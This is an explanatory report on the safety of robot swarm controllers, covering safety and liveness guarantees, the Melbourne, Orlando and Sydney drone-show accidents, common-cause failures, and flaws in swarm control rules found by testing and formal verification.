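# Robot swarm controllers in safety-critical use and the guarantees needed before deployment

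## Swarm controllers and what a guarantee says

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by local rules, without a central decision-maker. Each robot senses its surroundings, exchanges messages with nearby robots and runs a controller, a program that uses this information to choose the robot's next action. All the robots in a swarm usually run the same controller. Engineers write some controllers by hand and train others. A trained controller is called a policy and is usually a neural network.

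Swarm robotics was inspired by ants, fish and birds, and research on it grew quickly in the early 2000s. IRIDIA, the artificial-intelligence laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, describes the field as the design of robot groups that need no outside infrastructure or central control. For years the robots were small and stayed indoors. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) reported the first decentralised flock of multicopters to fly stably outdoors, with up to ten aircraft, each steering by information it received from others nearby. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) reported 100 drones resolving route conflicts among themselves within a circle 125 metres in radius.

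Much of the appeal of swarms is that they can keep working after losing a robot, and they can also grow. According to HTX, the science and technology agency of Singapore's home affairs ministry, each robot interacts only with its closest neighbours and has no information about the whole group. This keeps the robots simple, but it also means that no single robot can notice when the group as a whole is going wrong. In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) attribute the main benefits of swarms to self-organisation, which engineers rarely use and have little practice in making safe. They proposed ten questions for engineers to answer before any swarm leaves the laboratory.

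### Swarms, planned fleets and scripted shows

News reports use "swarm" for almost any large group of drones. Anyone assessing safety needs a narrower definition, because which part of the system they must check depends on the design.

In a centrally planned fleet, one computer collects the positions of all the robots, calculates their routes and sends each robot its instructions. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, give the example of warehouses where a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) points out that this arrangement requires the central computer to be running, to be reachable by every robot, and to have enough computing power to solve the control problem for all of them.

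A scripted swarm is a group of robots that follow timed paths computed in advance, as in a drone light show, rather than coordinating by local rules. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) lists six conditions for a true swarm: there are several robots, they are similar to one another, they show a recognisable group behaviour, each acts on what it senses, they influence one another locally, and they have no leader. By the paper's scoring, a drone show fails two of these conditions, because its drones do not act on what they sense and someone else directs the whole display.

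They also point out that a successful demonstration does not settle whether a product is a swarm. Six objects moving in a circle might be parts of one turntable, vehicles on preset paths, or robots reacting to each other. The recorded motion can be identical in all three cases, so an assessor has to look at the controller.

Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone Swarms*, rates central control as easier to test, simulate and certify than decentralised swarming, and considers formal guarantees "significantly more difficult" once real-time interactions determine what the drones do. He spent years on bird-like flocking at Eötvös University in Budapest and helped found a company in 2015 to sell the results, but demand for decentralised swarms never really came, and the company turned to light shows and central control. He has a product to sell, so one might discount his view a little, but Zhou and Hunt,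 who argue for more swarming, also concede that pure swarms lack the formal verifiability that industrial certification requires.

Both papers recommend mixing central and decentralised control. Vásárhelyi would decentralise only where it clearly helps, for example in last-minute collision avoidance. Zhou and Hunt propose fleets that follow a central planner in good conditions and switch to local rules when the radio link fails, the planner is overloaded or someone is jamming the signal. Because the local rules take over when conditions are bad, months of smooth running under the planner are weak evidence of how well those rules work.

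### From one robot's rule to the group's behaviour

Under one simple rule, each robot moves towards the average position of the neighbours it detects but stays at least two metres from each. Six robots start on a straight track at 0, 4, 8, 20, 24 and 28 metres, and each detects others up to ten metres away. The robots at 0 and 8 close in on the one at 4 until they are two metres from it, and the same happens around the robot at 24. Although every robot follows the rule exactly, the swarm splits into two tight clumps, and the gap between them grows from 12 metres to 16.

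This is emergent behaviour, which the whole swarm produces through interactions and which isn't written in any single robot's rules. It can be useful as well as harmful. Vega and Nowzari describe robots that drive forward at constant speed, each with a sensor that detects only whether another robot is somewhere in the cone ahead. The robot turns as sharply as it can one way if the sensor detects another robot, and the other way if it doesn't. With a suitable speed, turning rate and field of view, the group settles into a rotating circle, although the rule doesn't specify a circle, a centre or the number of robots.

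Testing one robot on a bench won't reveal the split, because a robot running the clumping rule with no neighbours stands still. The split appears only when several robots start in particular positions with a particular sensing range.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two robots coming closer than two metres. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every robot returning to base. One recording of two robots 1.9 metres apart refutes the safety property, but no finite recording can refute the liveness property, because a missing robot might still return later. In practice, engineers add a deadline, such as twenty minutes. The requirement then becomes a safety property, in which the bad event is the deadline passing with a robot still out.

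A controller that keeps every drone on the ground meets the distance requirement but is useless, and controllers in real use can fail in the same way less obviously. Suppose each robot stops whenever another comes within nine metres and stays put until the other leaves. Two robots that meet head-on will both stop and wait for each other indefinitely, and a third that arrives will stop behind them. On a warehouse floor this causes a traffic jam. In the air it is worse, because a hovering drone drains its battery and comes down wherever it happens to be. Checking a safety property without also checking a liveness property can therefore lead to the harm that the safety property was meant to prevent.

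### The form of every guarantee

A guarantee is a statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". The nine-metre rule is simple enough to illustrate both the assumptions and the property.

Suppose each robot moves at no more than 5 metres per second, starts braking within 0.2 seconds of another robot coming within nine metres, and then slows by at least 5 metres per second every second. It travels at most 5 × 0.2 = 1 metre before braking. While braking from speed *v* at rate *a*, it travels at most *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 25/10 = 2.5 metres. Each robot therefore travels at most 3.5 metres and the two together at most 7, leaving at least two of the nine metres between them. The argument applies to every pair, so it holds for a swarm of any size, as long as all the robots start more than nine metres apart, detect each other accurately in every direction and stay where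 they stop.

If the delay grows to one second, two robots flying at each other with a closing speed of 10 metres per second meet after 0.9 seconds, before either has begun to brake. The proof is still correct, but it establishes nothing here because one of its assumptions no longer holds. If the robots learn each other's positions by radio, the most likely cause of the longer delay is that there are too many robots sending messages over the same channel. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of robots, even though that number doesn't appear in the arithmetic. A usable guarantee comes with an operating envelope, the conditions (wind, radio quality, number of robots) under which it is valid.

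Guarantees also differ in strength. The braking argument covers every behaviour of its model, in which no two robots get closer than two metres, whichever way they fly and in whatever order they meet. For more complicated rules, model checking can also cover every behaviour by automatically examining each state that a mathematical model can reach. Ordinary model checking handles one swarm size at a time. Imperial College London's *Verification of Swarm Systems* project (2012 to 2020) developed techniques that verify swarms of any size, including those in which some robots are faulty or robots join and leave during operation.

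Some dangers can't be ruled out, only assigned a probability, and the Imperial project also built tools for probabilistic models. Suppose a robot will brake in time if it receives at least one of three successive position messages from a neighbour, and each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, the robot misses all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. This probabilistic guarantee depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a jammer or a damaged antenna blocks all three messages together, the calculation is far too optimistic.

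When no model is good enough to calculate with, engineers can still run the swarm many times under randomly chosen conditions and count the failures. If the true failure rate were one run in a thousand or higher, the chance of 2,995 runs without a failure would be below 5 per cent. So 2,995 such runs show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand fails, provided that the runs were independent and their conditions match those the swarm will meet in service. This is a modest result for so many runs, because a swarm that flies once a day reaches its thousandth flight in under three years.

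Where the model is crude, I would be wary of ranking a statement about all behaviours above the others. An exhaustive proof that assumes robots brake perfectly in still air may be worth less than a few thousand properly run trials in wind.

### Proof and permission

A certified controller comes with a checkable proof that it has stated properties. Approval is a regulator's permission to operate, and either can exist without the other. In September 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the Las Vegas police to have one pilot oversee up to four drones at once, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drones' maker, Skydio (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"). That permission covers an operator, a type of aircraft and a number of drones per pilot, but it doesn't prove what the software will do.

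A theorem about a controller also does not guarantee permission to deploy the system. The journalist Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that at a firefighting contest in Alaska in June 2026, one team's capsule for dropping fire suppressant failed to get FAA approval, and the team had to improvise with vacuum-sealed bags. A proof about the flight controller would not have helped, because the obstacle was the capsule.

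### Where swarms are in use or planned

Most of the large robot groups in use in 2026 are planned fleets or scripted swarms. Swarms in the strict sense are mostly still in trials, and their developers are working hardest on emergency response.

Teams in the Alaskan contest had to find a fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres and put it out within ten minutes of ignition. University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* describes the entry of one finalist, AURA Foresight, in which sensors identify possible ignitions and swarms of flying robots go to verify them. The organiser, XPRIZE (2026), announced that AURA met the ten-minute limit for detection and came third, but no team won the final prize. Mouallem reports that the defence company Anduril, which came first, missed its first two test fires. A missed fire is a liveness failure, and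 people downwind could die from it even if no drone collides with anything.

KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026) describes heavier drones, about 10 by 12 feet across, which the fire service in Aspen, Colorado, plans to launch as early as 2027. Five of them can carry 500 to 1,000 gallons of finished foam. So far they have worked only on prescribed burns. Their maker, Seneca, designed them to work in a swarm. An aircraft of that size could kill a firefighter underneath it, so buyers have good reason to ask which computer decides where each one goes.

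Local rules are best justified in search and rescue inside buildings or underground. Zhou and Hunt point out that losing radio contact with the base is an expected part of such missions. A fault could make a robot collide with a trapped person, or leave rescuers believing that an unsearched room is clear.

Inspection looks quite different. The New York Power Authority received a multi-drone approval in January 2026, and Skydio describes one pilot starting up to four pre-programmed inspections at once. Those drones follow a plan, but the physical danger is much the same as with a swarm, since a drone could fall on someone or fly into equipment.

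According to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Drones Taking Off in Ag*, drones treated 16.4 million acres in the US in 2025, up from 3.7 million in 2023. The figure includes drones of every kind. Vásárhelyi lists precision agriculture among the typical uses of central control. A sprayer in the wrong place can put chemicals on a field worker or a neighbour's land. Warehouses also rely on central planners, but Zhou and Hunt suggest switching congested areas to local rules until the jam clears. A mistake there could drive a loaded robot into a worker.

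Light shows use by far the most robots. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* lists 33,615 drones in the air at once in Sichuan, China, on 20 May 2026. Because so many aircraft follow a shared timetable, the main danger is a common-cause failure, one event that makes many robots fail at once, such as a gust too strong for the drones to hold position or an error in the data they all use. Shows also draw crowds, and drones have come down at several of them.

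## Three drone-swarm accidents and their causes

Drones fell in large numbers at light shows in Melbourne in 2023, Orlando in 2024 and Sydney in 2026. The two Australian accidents injured nobody. In Orlando a drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

The three accidents show how a fleet can fail because of factors outside its controller, namely the weather, the settings people enter, the radio links and the emergency procedures. These factors also affect self-organising swarms, and a proof about a swarm's controller usually assumes that most of them will cause no problems. The accidents can't show how local rules or trained policies fail, because all three groups were scripted swarms, which used neither.

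### Melbourne: wind beyond the limit

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a company called the Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands, and 427 of them ended up in the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight from flight logs, security cameras and a recording of the control laptop's screen. Its report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), gives the sequence almost second by second.

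Each drone weighed 725 grams and followed its own list of timed waypoints, passing as close as about 1.5 metres to its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other, so only accurate positions and timing kept them apart. The manufacturer, Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 metres per second.

Thirteen minutes before launch, the wind on the ground was 7 metres per second. The pilot pointed out that it might be stronger at the altitude where the drones would fly, but nobody measured it there. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to measure the wind. The pre-flight checklists didn't mention this, and neither the pilot nor the copilot realised that the plan was among their papers for the event.

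They were also short of time. The port authority had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes and had refused when the operator asked for a later slot because of the forecast. A boat's mast blocked the planned route, and the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show to clear it. The ATSB thought someone familiar with the software would have needed about five minutes. A minute before the show began, the pilot answered "terrified" to the last checklist item, which concerned the pilot's confidence.

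| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot ordered the launch, which started a ten-second countdown. |
| About 18:30:40 | The laptop displayed errors for 45 drones that were out of position. |
| About 18:31:10 | Another 78 drones were out of position. |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically set off for the show area over the water. |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot saw drones at the top falling into one another. |
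| 18:31:43 | The pilot ordered the swarm to loiter (hold position) but had not selected any drones, so the command failed. |
| 18:31:48 | A second loiter command reached every connected drone. The first autopilot failure appeared. |
| 18:32:15 | Ten drones had autopilot failures. The pilot had never seen more than one at a time. |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The laptop lost contact with almost 400 drones. |

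The crew had about half a minute between the first errors and the automatic departure. They saw that drones were out of position but didn't connect this with the wind. The laptop was already displaying the wind speed, which its software calculated from the drones' tilt and motor speed. The displayed speed reached the limit within seconds of take-off, then rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds as the swarm moved into the show area. Damoda had added this display in a recent software version, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it was there, and the software gave no warning when the wind passed the limit.

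The loiter command could not work in such a wind. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so a wind of 18.5 metres per second pushes more than five times as hard as one of 8. A drone has to lean into the wind to hold its position. Damoda found that the motors had gone to full power and that drones had tilted by as much as 53 degrees. At that angle only about 60 per cent of the thrust points upwards, and the drones sank even in loiter mode. The summary of the ATSB's report attributes most of the losses to failsafe modes (automatic emergency actions such as landing on the spot), but the more detailed analysis points to the wind, because most drones were still in loiter mode when contact ended.

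Holding height and drifting might not have been better. A jetty open to the public was at most an estimated 54 metres from the show's boundary, and a drone carried at 18.5 metres per second covers that distance in about three seconds. The operator's rules required 70 metres for a show 120 metres high, and the pilot had raised this one to 126 metres, above the permitted height. The ATSB calculated that the drones needed more than 100 metres of clear space in a wind of 16 metres per second.

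An engineer could have proved in three steps that these drones would never collide. The planned paths stay at least 1.5 metres apart, each drone stays within a certain distance of its path, and twice that distance is less than 1.5 metres. The second step depends on the wind staying below 8 metres per second, so the proof would not have applied to this flight. The loiter command and the calculation of the clear space around the show relied on the same wind limit, so a single bad assumption undermined all three protections.

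Writing the proof could still have exposed a weakness in the design. The laptop reported a "too far" error only when a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its target. Two neighbours 1.5 metres apart would collide if each drifted 0.75 metres towards the other, or less given their width, so they could collide before either error appeared. A steady wind makes this less likely because it pushes neighbours the same way, but turbulence can push them together.

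The operator now flies a single drone at show height to measure the wind before a launch. It also assigns two approved pilots to every show, requires the crew to decide at fixed points in the launch sequence whether to continue, and limits interruptions before the launch. The test flight is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it checks the wind where the drones will fly. Because the wind can still rise after the test, the ATSB recommended that Damoda add a warning to the software. Damoda had said this was technically possible but had not committed to it. The ATSB also asked the operator to make sure pilots understand each software change before they fly with it.

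### Orlando: a show in the wrong place

The accident at Lake Eola in Orlando on 21 December 2024 happened under a clear sky, with wind of only about 3 metres per second, and weather played no part in it. The operator, Sky Elements, had laid out 500 drones of about one kilogram each on a small peninsula. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first published its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* and completed its final report in September 2026.

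Shortly before the show, about five drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had faults. Every other drone then showed green. The layers of drones rose unevenly at take-off, and drones collided as they moved towards their first picture. More than forty came down, and one flew towards the audience.

In its preliminary report, the NTSB said that the crew had never sent the file containing the final flight paths and that the centre of the show was misaligned with the launch site. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news account of the final report, the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre correctly over the launch site. The centre entered in the software was about 5 metres from the intended spot, so the software gave drones the wrong flight paths and several crossed during take-off.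 When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The other two may have been the ones the crew removed, in which case they did no harm.

The show's compass heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. Together the errors brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

The geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers an automatic response when a drone crosses it, was also wrong. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. A stray drone could therefore travel 4 metres further before the system reacted. This error was smaller than the 18-metre shift, but it removed some of the space that might have made up for the shift.

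After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. According to the NTSB, the pilot judged this the safest course, given the steps needed to pause the show and recover the drones, and the paths they would have to fly. The remaining drones finished the show and landed normally. That doesn't prove the decision was right, since the pilot could not have known in those seconds whether more drones had faulty paths. But stopping could also have been dangerous. In a scripted swarm, the planned show may be the only set of movements that anyone has checked for collisions, so stopping it could send hundreds of drones along unchecked paths.

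A proof that the planned paths never cross would not have revealed the wrong centre, because such a proof holds only if each drone starts where its path begins. Before take-off, software can compare each drone's measured position with the first point on its path and keep the motors off if they differ by more than, say, half a metre. This check would have caught a 5-metre error, and it might also have caught the missing file if the old paths began somewhere else. The green lights showed only that the drones were ready to fly, whichever paths were loaded.

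Someone also has to compare the heading and the geofence with the approved plan, because a drone can start in the right place and still fly a show that points the wrong way. WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to do this. The company now requires the chief pilot or a second-in-command to verify the set-up before launch, and it has added set-up time and pilot training. Any procedure for releasing a swarm controller should include such launch checks. The second person has to use a separate record of the current settings, because someone working from the same out-of-date laptop could still approve the wrong geofence.

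### Sydney: 89 emergency landings

On 25 May 2026, Skymagic was flying about 1,000 drones over Cockle Bay in Sydney for the Vivid festival when 89 of them came down. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation into their loss in "water and ground collisions" and expected to finish in the last quarter of the year. The investigators have released no findings, so the explanation comes mainly from Skymagic.

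Skymagic blamed an unexpected change in radio frequency after take-off. In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the company said that some drones lost positional accuracy and began failsafe landings. The pilots then stopped the rest of the fleet in the air, assessed the situation and sent the unaffected drones home. The company thought foul play unlikely but had not ruled it out.

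The statement does not specify which signal failed. *Skymagic RPAS accident*, a summary by the law firm Carter Capner, says that the 89 drones lost their GPS signal. Show drones can also depend on a second signal. The drones in Melbourne received corrections from a ground station, which improved their positioning accuracy from several metres to centimetres. If Skymagic's drones work similarly, losing only the corrections could make their position errors larger than the gaps between them, even with satellites in full view.

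Accounts also differ on where the drones fell. Skymagic told LBC (2026) that all 89 landed in the water. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 did and six came down on a boardwalk, while Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* mentions boardwalks and a bridge. Skymagic said that no drone left the safety boundary. A harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* thought that drones were well outside their zone and said that one fell within metres of people. A drone could have fallen that close without leaving the boundary if some workers were standing inside it. Flight data should settle whether any drones left the boundary, which matters more for safety than how many were lost.

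In a trade-press article, DroneXL (2026) argues that the failsafe worked as designed and that the problem was whatever triggered it in so many drones within seconds. Taken separately, each drone's failsafe did work as designed. A drone that can't establish its position can't hold its place in a formation, and landing immediately limits how far it strays. But fleet designers have to expect one radio disturbance to reach many drones, so the landing must also be safe when dozens of drones land at once. In a layered formation, a descending drone may hit one still holding position below it.

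A proof of Skymagic's controller could have confirmed that a drone begins to land when its position becomes unreliable. Extended to the whole fleet, the proof could also have shown whether landing drones might hit other drones. It would not have predicted the radio disturbance, and a probabilistic proof that assumed the drones failed independently would have made 89 landings seem almost impossible. The festival cancelled that night's second show and the shows on the next two days. It later cancelled all the remaining drone shows, Cove reports.

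### Why drones fail together

In an accident in Britain, one of 540 drones failed independently of the rest. The drone, the same model as those in Orlando, left its formation and climbed to 196 metres. According to the AAIB, which investigates air accidents in the UK, vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height. Its controller added thrust because it was falsely reading a descent. When the drone crossed its geofence, the motors cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the area the operator had kept clear.

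One falling drone can kill, so independent failures still need attention, but they are much easier to plan for. Suppose each of 500 drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a show, and no failure affects another. On average, one drone falls every two shows. The chance of ten or more falling at the same show is about one in six billion.

If a gust or a radio disturbance also brought down 400 drones within a minute or so at one show in every thousand, the average loss would rise only from 0.5 to 0.9 drones per show. An operator who tracks average losses might see nothing alarming, and a few hundred successful shows would not rule out the risk. Losing many drones to a single cause in this way is a common-cause failure, and wind caused one on roughly this scale in Melbourne.

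Spare drones don't protect a swarm against a single event that disables most of it, because they fly in the same wind, use the same radio channels and usually run the same program with the same settings. Self-organising swarms are vulnerable for the same reason. They can keep working after losing a robot, but this helps much less when most of the robots fail together than when they fail one at a time.

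An assessor can look for common causes by listing everything the robots share and asking what happens if each item fails for all of them. For the three shows, the list would include the wind, the correction signal, the Wi-Fi network, the control laptop, the show file and the pilot. The assessor can ask the same question about the safeguards, because several of the Melbourne crew's safeguards depended on the same wind limit.

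### Emergency actions for a whole fleet

The accidents also show that an emergency action suited to one drone can be dangerous when many drones use it at once. In Melbourne the standard response to an autopilot failure was to send the drone back to its launch point. The ATSB noted that giving this command to the whole swarm would probably cause many collisions, because the drones could not detect one another. The pilot therefore tried to bring faulty drones back individually while errors appeared on hundreds. Once the laptop had lost contact with a drone, the pilot could not select it.

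| Emergency action | What it needs in order to be safe | What happened or could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Enough thrust and a reliable position | It failed in Melbourne's wind. Skymagic reported that it worked for the unaffected drones in Sydney. |
| Return to the launch point | A clear path for every drone | Drones without sensors can collide as they converge. |
| Land on the spot | Empty air and clear ground below | Drones in Sydney came down in the harbour and reportedly on a boardwalk. |
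| Cut the motors | Nobody underneath, including where a falling drone may drift | The British drone fell 50 metres beyond the cleared area. |
| Continue the show | Correct paths in all the remaining drones | The remaining drones in Orlando landed safely. |

Collision-avoidance sensors would make some of these actions safer, but not in every accident. In Orlando's light wind, drones that could detect one another might have avoided the crossings at take-off. In Melbourne, the motors were already at full power, so the drones had no spare thrust for dodging.

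Proof could help more with the emergency rules than with the original causes, because engineers know those rules in advance and can examine what happens if one drone, half the fleet or every drone follows them. One safety property to prove is that no two drones collide on the way down. The property also needs a deadline for landing, because the Melbourne drones could hover for only about 26 minutes on a full battery. If 500 of them landed one at a time, two seconds apart, the last would touch down nearly 17 minutes after the order. The pilot would have to give that order within about nine minutes of take-off, but the show was due to last ten.

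## Faults in the control rules themselves

Wind, wrong settings and, by the operator's account, a radio disturbance brought down the drones in Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney. A swarm controller can also fail in calm air with correct settings, because its rules are wrong or work only in situations its designers anticipated. Most documented cases come from laboratories and simulators, where researchers look for failures. These cases are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in service.

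### Robots that get in each other's way

Many controllers steer a robot by adding up imaginary forces. Obstacles and neighbours push the robot away, its goal or its place in a formation pulls it, and it moves in the direction of the total. Each force is sensible alone, but together they can cancel out. Suppose an obstacle approaches a drone from the west and pushes it east with a strength of 3, while two neighbours on its east side each push it west with a strength of 1.5. The total is zero, so the drone hovers until the obstacle hits it.

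*Swarmbug* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2021) records a crash of this kind in a simulation of Adaptive Swarm, a published program that flies a leader and several followers in formation. The program is not a swarm in the strict sense because it has a leader, but each drone still steers by forces from its neighbours. A moving obstacle drove one follower towards another, which then had to avoid two neighbours and the obstacle while keeping its place in the formation. The second follower barely moved, and the obstacle struck it, though it would have dodged easily if it had been flying alone.

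The same team then built a tool that adds a hostile drone to a simulated swarm. The intruder chases, herds or splits the others without ramming them, and the tool favours tests that provoke new reactions. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues ran it for 24 hours on each of four published programs. They counted a run as failed if a drone in the swarm crashed or the mission took more than about twice its usual time. The 4,684 failed runs included 42 distinct failures with 15 root causes, and the programs' developers acknowledged all 42 failures.

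In a search-and-rescue program, the intruder pushed two drones into a corner. Both tried to escape to the same spot and collided, because the program didn't check the escape path for obstacles. In Adaptive Swarm, the intruder chased one follower until it blocked another behind a wall. The leader measured the swarm's progress by the drones' average position, which kept advancing as the leader flew on. The leader therefore didn't wait, and eventually the whole group was stuck. The researchers reproduced this deadlock with real drones. An observer would have seen several drones hovering a safe distance apart and might not have noticed a problem until the mission was late.

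The tested controllers were research programs, and the team could test only four of the 46 algorithms with available code. Twenty were incomplete or would not run, and another 22 either lacked cooperation between drones or could not accommodate an intruder. Commercial controllers may be better, but a buyer can't assume so without seeing comparable tests.

### Bad settings and missing rules

Every controller contains numbers that somebody has to choose, such as the distance at which a drone starts to react to an object. In their 2021 study, Jung and colleagues changed one number at a time in the program Adaptive Swarm, without changing its rules, and reran thousands of variations of a mission that had ended in a crash.

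| Setting and original value | Successful runs after doubling it | Successful runs after cutting it by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which drones react to objects (0.3 m) | 100% | 10% |
| Desired distance between drones (0.7 m) | 88% | 48% |
| Strength of the push away from obstacles | 96% | 42% |

Doubling the push away from obstacles reduced crashes, but it did so by making the drones less likely to get anywhere. They often stalled or flew backwards when they detected an obstacle, even a distant one. A table of crash rates does not show this trade-off between safety and liveness. A bad setting may also go unnoticed for months and cause trouble only when the swarm moves to a narrower site.

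Other faults are gaps in the rules. In Adaptive Swarm, the followers avoided the leader, but the leader had no rule for avoiding followers. The developer had assumed the leader would always be well ahead. Three days of testing without the team's tool did not expose the gap. In a later laboratory flight with real drones, an intruder pushed the leader backwards, and the leader forced a follower into a wall.

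Repairs can introduce new faults. In Adaptive Swarm, the pull on a straggling drone towards the group grew with distance until it outweighed the push away from a wall, and the drone flew into the wall. Jung and colleagues capped the pull, which stopped the crashes but often left the swarm stuck, so they needed a second repair. When they applied all their repairs together, two conflicted, and they had to retune the reaction distance by hand. Testing each patch separately is therefore not enough to test the complete controller.

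### A robot that half fails

A robot that fails completely can harm a swarm less than one that fails partially. *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) reports trials in which ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, had to travel as a group to an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. At least five robots had to take part for this to work.

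To stay together, any robot that had not needed to dodge for 2.5 seconds turned towards the centre of the group. It estimated the centre from its neighbours' flashing infrared lights. A robot that fails completely stops flashing and becomes an ordinary obstacle. If only its motors fail, it keeps flashing, so its neighbours keep turning towards it and it anchors the swarm.

| Fault | Average time for the swarm to leave the faulty robots behind |
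|---|---|
| Notional fault that causes no delay | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

The group slowed down and bunched around one stationary, faulty robot. Sometimes a healthy robot stayed behind, circling it, after the others had escaped. With two faulty robots, up to three healthy ones stayed behind even in successful runs. In a building search, a swarm held back this way could leave rooms unsearched while most of its robots reported no fault.

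Adding robots makes this problem worse. The swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots, so a larger swarm has further to go before it is clear of the faulty robot. Its speed falls by the same factor, so the escape time grows in direct proportion to the number of robots. From the ten-robot trials, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated the escape time at 87.9 seconds per robot.

The calculation also assumes that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, and that the swarm can cope as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed. A swarm of 40 needs 40 × 87.9 seconds, or about 59 minutes, to escape. The chance that a given robot fails within that time is 1 − e^(−59/480), or about 11.5 per cent. On average 4.6 of the 40 robots fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four. Its modelled reliability is about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a swarm of 20. If robots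 last 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 reaches 0.9.

The figure of 40 is not a reliable limit for other swarms. The eight-hour average comes from a 2003 study of 13 robots, the one-tenth limit is extrapolated from trials with ten robots, and the model treats every failure as the anchoring kind. The reasoning behind the figure is sounder. If failures become more frequent and recovery takes longer as a swarm grows, the swarm will stop working at some size.

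Millard (2016) likewise warned that adding robots can't solve the problems that partly failed ones cause. More recent work treats abandoning or shutting down faulty robots as a practical remedy for anchoring. But *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that this leaves fewer working robots, which matters on long missions that need a minimum number. It also identifies gradual degradation as one of the most common causes of failure. A robot that wears out slowly may spend a long time partly failed, which is the state that does the most damage.

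### Old and missing information

Robots act on information that is always slightly out of date. If a neighbour flies at 5 metres per second and its last message is 0.4 seconds old, it may be two metres from its reported position. Lost messages can cause the same delay, since at ten messages a second, losing three in a row means the information is 0.4 seconds old before the next one arrives.

Slow robots can collide because they act on outdated observations. Theorists often study robots that occupy separate places on a ring and repeat a cycle of looking, computing and moving. Suppose one robot sees that the next place is empty, chooses to move there and then pauses. A second robot also sees that the place is empty and moves in. The first robot then completes its move and the two collide, although each obeyed its rule.

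Bérard, Millet and colleagues (2013), in *Formal Verification of Mobile Robot Protocols*, examined a published rule for robots that explore a ring forever without two ever sharing a place. They used model checking, allowing any finite delay between a robot's look and its move, and found a sequence of events that broke the safety requirement. They then corrected the rule and verified the new version.

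In the field, this fault would cause near misses, mostly when the radio channel is busy or the robots' processors are overloaded. Engineers who later replay the same positions may find nothing wrong, because the replay removes the delay. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists communication delay and error among the main difficulties in verifying learned controllers for robot groups.

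### Published proofs that were wrong

The ring-exploration rule is one of several published robot algorithms that failed a mechanical check. *Model Checking of Robot Gathering* (Doan, Bonnet and Ogata, 2018) checked an algorithm meant to gather robots on a ring in one place, found counterexamples, and traced them to design errors. Researchers in this field usually supply informal proofs with their algorithms. *Swarms of Mobile Robots* (Courtieu, Rieg and colleagues, 2022) cited several such findings and called handwritten proofs "error-prone, and sometimes erroneous".

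One reason handwritten proofs of control rules can be wrong is the number of cases they must cover. Five identical robots can occupy five of the 12 places on a ring in 792 ways. If each robot may be about to look or about to move, there are 792 × 2⁵ = 25,344 combinations, not counting the different moves the robots may have chosen. A human author sorts these into a few groups of cases that seem alike, and overlooking one group can invalidate the proof.

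Unstated assumptions are another cause. Courtieu and colleagues warn that a barely noticeable change in the assumptions can dramatically alter an algorithm's behaviour, and that such changes have led to wrong published results. A typical example is whether a robot can pause between looking and moving, which may take up half a sentence in a paper but can determine whether two robots collide.

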